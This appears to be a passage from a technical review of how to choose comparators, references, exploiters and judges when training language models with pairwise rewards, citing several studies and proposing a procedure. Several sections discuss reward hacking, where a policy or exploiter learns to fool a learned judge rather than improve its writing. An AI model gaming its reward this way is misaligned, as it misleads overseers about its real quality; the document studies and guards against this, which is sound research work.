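Removing comparators too early makes forgetting and cycling more likely, while keeping all of them wastes comparisons on opponents that the policy always beats. The best evidence for both problems comes from games. In *Digital Red Queen*, lengthening the history from one champion to ten cut the number of three-way cycles by 77%. Among the predator and prey robots, an archive that dropped redundant champions did somewhat better than one that kept them all.

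In the multiplayer results, a third past version added just 0.1 points, but training lasted only three rounds, so there was hardly any history to forget. The small gain therefore doesn't establish that a language model needs only two past versions.

Lei and colleagues permanently remove a stored article from the pool the first time the policy beats it. If the policy later lost an ability that the article had tested, the reward might not reflect the loss. Stored text takes little space, so a trainer could check for such losses by returning a small share of the retired articles to training, an idea borrowed from the archives used in game training.

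### How to sample from the pool

Sampling rules address both cycling and overfitting. A small example shows why choosing good fixed proportions isn't enough.

Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The pool contains only B and C, and $w$ is the share of C. The win rates of the three styles against the pool are

$$\text{A: } 0.7 - 0.4w \qquad \text{B: } 0.5 + 0.2w \qquad \text{C: } 0.3 + 0.2w$$

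| Share of C | A wins | B wins | C wins | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 50% | 30% | A |
| 0.2 | 62% | 54% | 34% | A |
| 1/3 | 57% | 57% | 37% | A or B |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 40% | B |

The best reply is pure A when $w$ is below one third and pure B when it is above. Both policies have an exploitability of 0.2, because C beats A 70% of the time and A beats B equally often. Adjusting the proportions therefore changes which style beats the policy, but not how exploitable it is.

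Adding A to the pool so that all styles have equal shares doesn't help while those shares stay fixed. Every style then wins half its comparisons, so a policy that has settled on A wouldn't win more often by changing.

The weights have to change with the policy, as they do in AlphaStar's prioritised sampling. In the simplest version, the trainer draws each style in proportion to how often the policy loses to it, which pulls the policy towards an even mixture. With a cycle of this strength, the pull is weak. If the policy always uses A, A wins 45% of its comparisons and B and C would each win 53%, a difference that a judge's noise could easily hide. Changing the weights also can't make up for a missing comparator. With only B and C in the pool, the same rule leads the policy to pure B, because nothing in the pool beats B.

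### Do small differences between schedules mean anything?

Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested opponent choice directly on language models in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*. Two models from a pool answer the same instruction, the rest of the pool scores both answers, and the models train on the resulting preferences. Each model has a rating based on its past results. The "leader" in this Stackelberg game is an algorithm that chooses the instructions.

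The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. The default schedule starts with mismatched opponents and moves towards evenly matched ones.

| Setting | Models in the pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model baseline | 1 | 0.857 |
| Largest rating gap | 8 | 0.861 |
| Mismatched first, then even (default) | 8 | 0.865 |
| Smallest rating gap | 8 | 0.875 |
| Even first, then mismatched | 8 | 0.878 |
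| Smaller pool | 4 | 0.875 |
| Smaller pool | 6 | 0.880 |

The test has 956 problems, which gives each score a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.02. The best and worst schedules differ by about 16 problems, or 1.1 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. A paired test would be more sensitive because both models answered the same problems, but the difference would be significant only if exactly one model was right on fewer than about 7% of them.

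The pool of six beat the pool of four by about five problems. It beat the single model by 22 problems, or about 1.5 standard errors, and it was the best of six trained variants, so some of its lead is probably luck. All six variants beat the baseline, but this is less convincing because the baseline score is uncertain. Hahn and colleagues elsewhere give 0.863 for the best untrained model in the pool, and the default schedule would be only 0.002 ahead of that.

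The amount of training also differed, with eight rounds for the default schedule and only two for the other three. Hahn and colleagues say the final scores aren't directly comparable. These results therefore don't support any particular schedule or pool size.

The same experiments provide somewhat better evidence about choosing prompts. Hahn and colleagues' leader tends to pick instructions that are hard but manageable and on which the two answers differ in quality by a suitable amount. An earlier system, Sparta Alignment, picks instructions at random but is otherwise similar. When both systems used DPO for training, choosing instructions adaptively raised the average score across 12 benchmarks from 0.524 to 0.548 in one pool of models and from 0.533 to 0.540 in another, but lowered it from 0.579 to 0.576 in a third. The paper's larger headline gains, of up to 7.4%, come from a version that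 also switched to GRPO.

### When to refresh stored references

Replacing references keeps the comparisons informative as the policy improves. It also limits overfitting, because the policy can't exploit one answer's weaknesses for long. The strongest evidence comes from language models.

Lei and colleagues collected five articles for each prompt, one from the starting policy and one from each of four stronger models. They then compared three ways of using these references to train the 7-billion-parameter writer. One is a static schedule that splits the prompts into two groups by difficulty in advance. Another is their full method, a dynamic schedule that moves to a stronger reference after each win.

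| Schedule | Average of three writing benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.17 ± 0.10 |
| Mixed difficulty, no schedule | 83.41 ± 0.23 |
| Static schedule | 83.83 ± 0.54 |
| Dynamic schedule | 84.49 ± 0.37 |

The dynamic schedule's lead of 1.1 points over no schedule is larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. Its lead of 0.7 over the static schedule is less certain. A well-chosen fixed set of references may be nearly as good. On WritingBench alone, the dynamic schedule scored 87.23, while fixed references from Qwen-Plus scored 86.98 in a run that used only one of the two prompt collections.

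A stricter promotion rule, such as requiring the policy to win at least three of four comparisons before the reference changes, would prevent many lucky promotions. A policy with a true win rate of 30% would pass this test only 8% of the time, while one with a true win rate of 70% would pass 65% of the time. The stricter rule requires more judge calls, and its effect on training is untested.

The source of new references affects whether cycling can occur. In Lei and colleagues' method, every article exists before training starts and each prompt moves through its list once, so the references can't cycle along with the policy. If the new references were instead the policy's latest outputs, cycling would become possible, and keeping a share of fixed comparators would be safer.

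Sibling comparators, like those in *Writing-Zero*, never go stale and need no refreshing.

Replacing the anchor is a separate decision. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, keeping the anchor fixed lowered the method's accuracy by 13.6 points.

### Whether to add exploiters

Exploiters address weaknesses that no existing member of the pool can expose. The evidence that they improve a policy comes from games, mainly from AlphaStar's ablations. The Go experiments show that a policy trained against one exploiter after another can still be vulnerable to the next.

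The closest evidence from language models comes from safety training. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used one tactic. An exploiter of a language policy may therefore need its own source of variety, such as different starting models or a reward for new tactics.

In writing, unlike in Go, an exploiter trained to beat a frozen writer may find it easier to fool the judge than to find a real weakness in the writing. Adding such an exploiter's answers to the pool would teach the policy to fool the judge in the same way.

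A second judge can help show whether an exploiter has found a weakness in the policy or a flaw in the training judge. Suppose the exploiter wins 70% of comparisons under the training judge. If it also wins about 70% under a different judge, it has probably found something the policy does badly, and its answers are useful comparators. If it wins only 50%, it has more likely found a flaw in the first judge, and its answers belong in that judge's training data instead. This test is adapted from game methods, and it can miss a flaw that both judges share.

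### When to update the judge

Changing the pool does not correct a judge that rewards the wrong thing. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied how much retraining the judge helps. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training a language model on people's preferences. *Overoptimisation* is, in effect, reward hacking against a learned reward model.

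In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human labellers, chose the better answer in each pair. A new reward model learned from those choices, and the policy then trained against it. Using a model as the labeller let Wolf and colleagues measure "true" quality throughout. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million.

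After the first round, a policy that had drifted far from its starting point received a negative score from the labeller. By the fourth round, policies that had drifted equally far received positive scores. The gap between the reward model's scores and the labeller's shrank with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

How the team reuses its data makes a difference. The table compares the main options.

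| Choice | Best option | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Combine the data from every round | Using only the newest data, or an equal-sized sample from all rounds, helped less |
| Reward models | The newest one is enough | Averaging old and new models gave no clear gain with small reward models |
| Starting point for the policy | The model from before reinforcement learning | Continuing from the last policy often carried old damage forward |

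Combining data from all rounds probably helps mainly because it provides more data. A sample drawn from all rounds, but only as large as one round's data, did only slightly better than the newest data alone. Averaging reward models became more competitive when the models had 160 million parameters, so the second row may not hold for large models.

Restarting the policy discards some progress but also removes behaviour learned from a flawed judge. When training continued from the latest policy, a policy that had overoptimised early usually didn't recover. Blending the latest weights with those from the start of the round led to steady improvement but didn't match a full restart within four rounds.

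These experiments had no comparators, since the reward models scored each answer alone. The simulated labeller was also perfectly consistent and, by definition, always right. Real labellers make mistakes and may like the same padding that a reward model scores too highly, so retraining on their choices could help less.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tests a fixed judge more directly. Its policy proposes research experiments, and a second model predicts their results so that the team doesn't have to run every one. As the policy changed, an unchanged predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance, so it steered training in the wrong direction more often than not. A predictor that the team regularly recalibrated on real results stayed at 61%.

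That comparison is uneven because the two predictors judged different proposals. In another test, both versions ranked the same proposals, and recalibration raised accuracy from 46% to 61%. This is good evidence that the judge's knowledge had gone out of date. But the recalibration relied on real experimental results, and a team that trains a writer would have to collect human judgments instead.

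Updating the judge also means that win rates from before and after the update can't be compared directly to measure progress. The same policy may have a win rate of 60% under the old judge and 55% under the new one. After each update, the team needs to use the new judge to compare some saved answers again.

### What each choice costs

When a policy writes several answers to each prompt, the compute needed for judging depends heavily on how many pairs are compared. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which trains a storytelling model, compares each story with one randomly chosen sibling. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains programming agents, compares every pair when there are fewer than five attempts, and otherwise runs about $\log_2 n + 2$ rounds that pair attempts with similar records. It compares successful attempts only with other successes and failed attempts only with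 other failures, so the table covers the case where all the attempts had the same outcome.

| Comparisons per prompt | 8 answers | 16 answers | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sibling | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| One stored reference | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Rounds of matched pairs | 20 | 48 | 112 |
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 496 |

Judging both orders doubles every number, a cost that Lei and colleagues avoided by always putting the policy's article second.

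Their budget is a useful guide for a small team. Preparing the prompts and references cost about $609 in fees for outside models and took 76 hours of GPU time. Each training run cost about $54 for the judge and took 192 GPU hours. A team can spread the expense of the references over many runs, but the computation for training recurs.

Stored models need more space and computation than stored responses. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and it has to generate a new answer each time it serves as an opponent. Five stored articles for each of 3,000 prompts would normally fit in a few hundred megabytes. Unlike fixed responses, though, a stored model can answer new prompts and give varied answers to old ones.

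Pools of models also need more judging. Hahn and colleagues estimate that a round of 64 contests in a pool of nine models takes about 576 model calls in their system. In one pool, about 41% of the contests on MATH ended in a draw, and draws produce no training pairs under DPO.

Weak and stale comparators waste computation in the same way. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward. If all eight win or all eight lose, the policy learns nothing from the group. Assuming independent results, this happens to fewer than 1% of groups when the policy has a 50% chance of winning each comparison, 17% when it has an 80% chance, and 66% when it has a 95% chance. The figure is also 66% when the comparator has a 95% chance of winning.

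### A procedure for a small team

The steps below assume one policy, a language model as the judge and a budget for a few training runs. The numerical limits are starting points, and the procedure as a whole is untested. A team that can't carry out every step should start with the references, the held-out checks and the judge.

1. Collect about five references per prompt, including one from the starting policy and others from several different models. Put them in order of quality. *Tested on language models.*
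2. Set aside some prompts, some references in different styles and a second judge from another model family. Use them only for checking. *Tested on language models as a check; the use of unseen opponents comes from coevolution.*
3. Measure the starting policy's win rate against each level of reference. Begin with a level where it wins between 20% and 80% of comparisons. *Tested on language models, apart from the exact limits.*
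4. Train with a penalty for leaving the anchor. If the policy's own outputs serve as comparators, take at least a quarter of the comparators from fixed sources. *Borrowed from games; the benefit of a fixed share rests on theory and small calculations.*
5. Move a prompt to a stronger reference after the policy wins three of four comparisons. Return to retired references in about a tenth of comparisons. *The upgrade is tested on language models; the return to old opponents is borrowed from games.*
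6. Save the policy at regular intervals. Compare the saved versions with one another on the held-out prompts, and give more training comparisons to any old version that starts to win again. *Borrowed from games.*
7. Have people compare a sample of the latest answers whenever the two judges begin to disagree, or at least once per run. Retrain the judge on all the labels collected so far, then restart the policy from the model before reinforcement learning. Plan for about three rounds. *Tested on small language models with a simulated labeller.*
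8. Before release, freeze the policy and train at least two exploiters against it from different starting points. Check their wins with the second judge and a few human readers, and report how much training each exploiter had. *Borrowed from games.*
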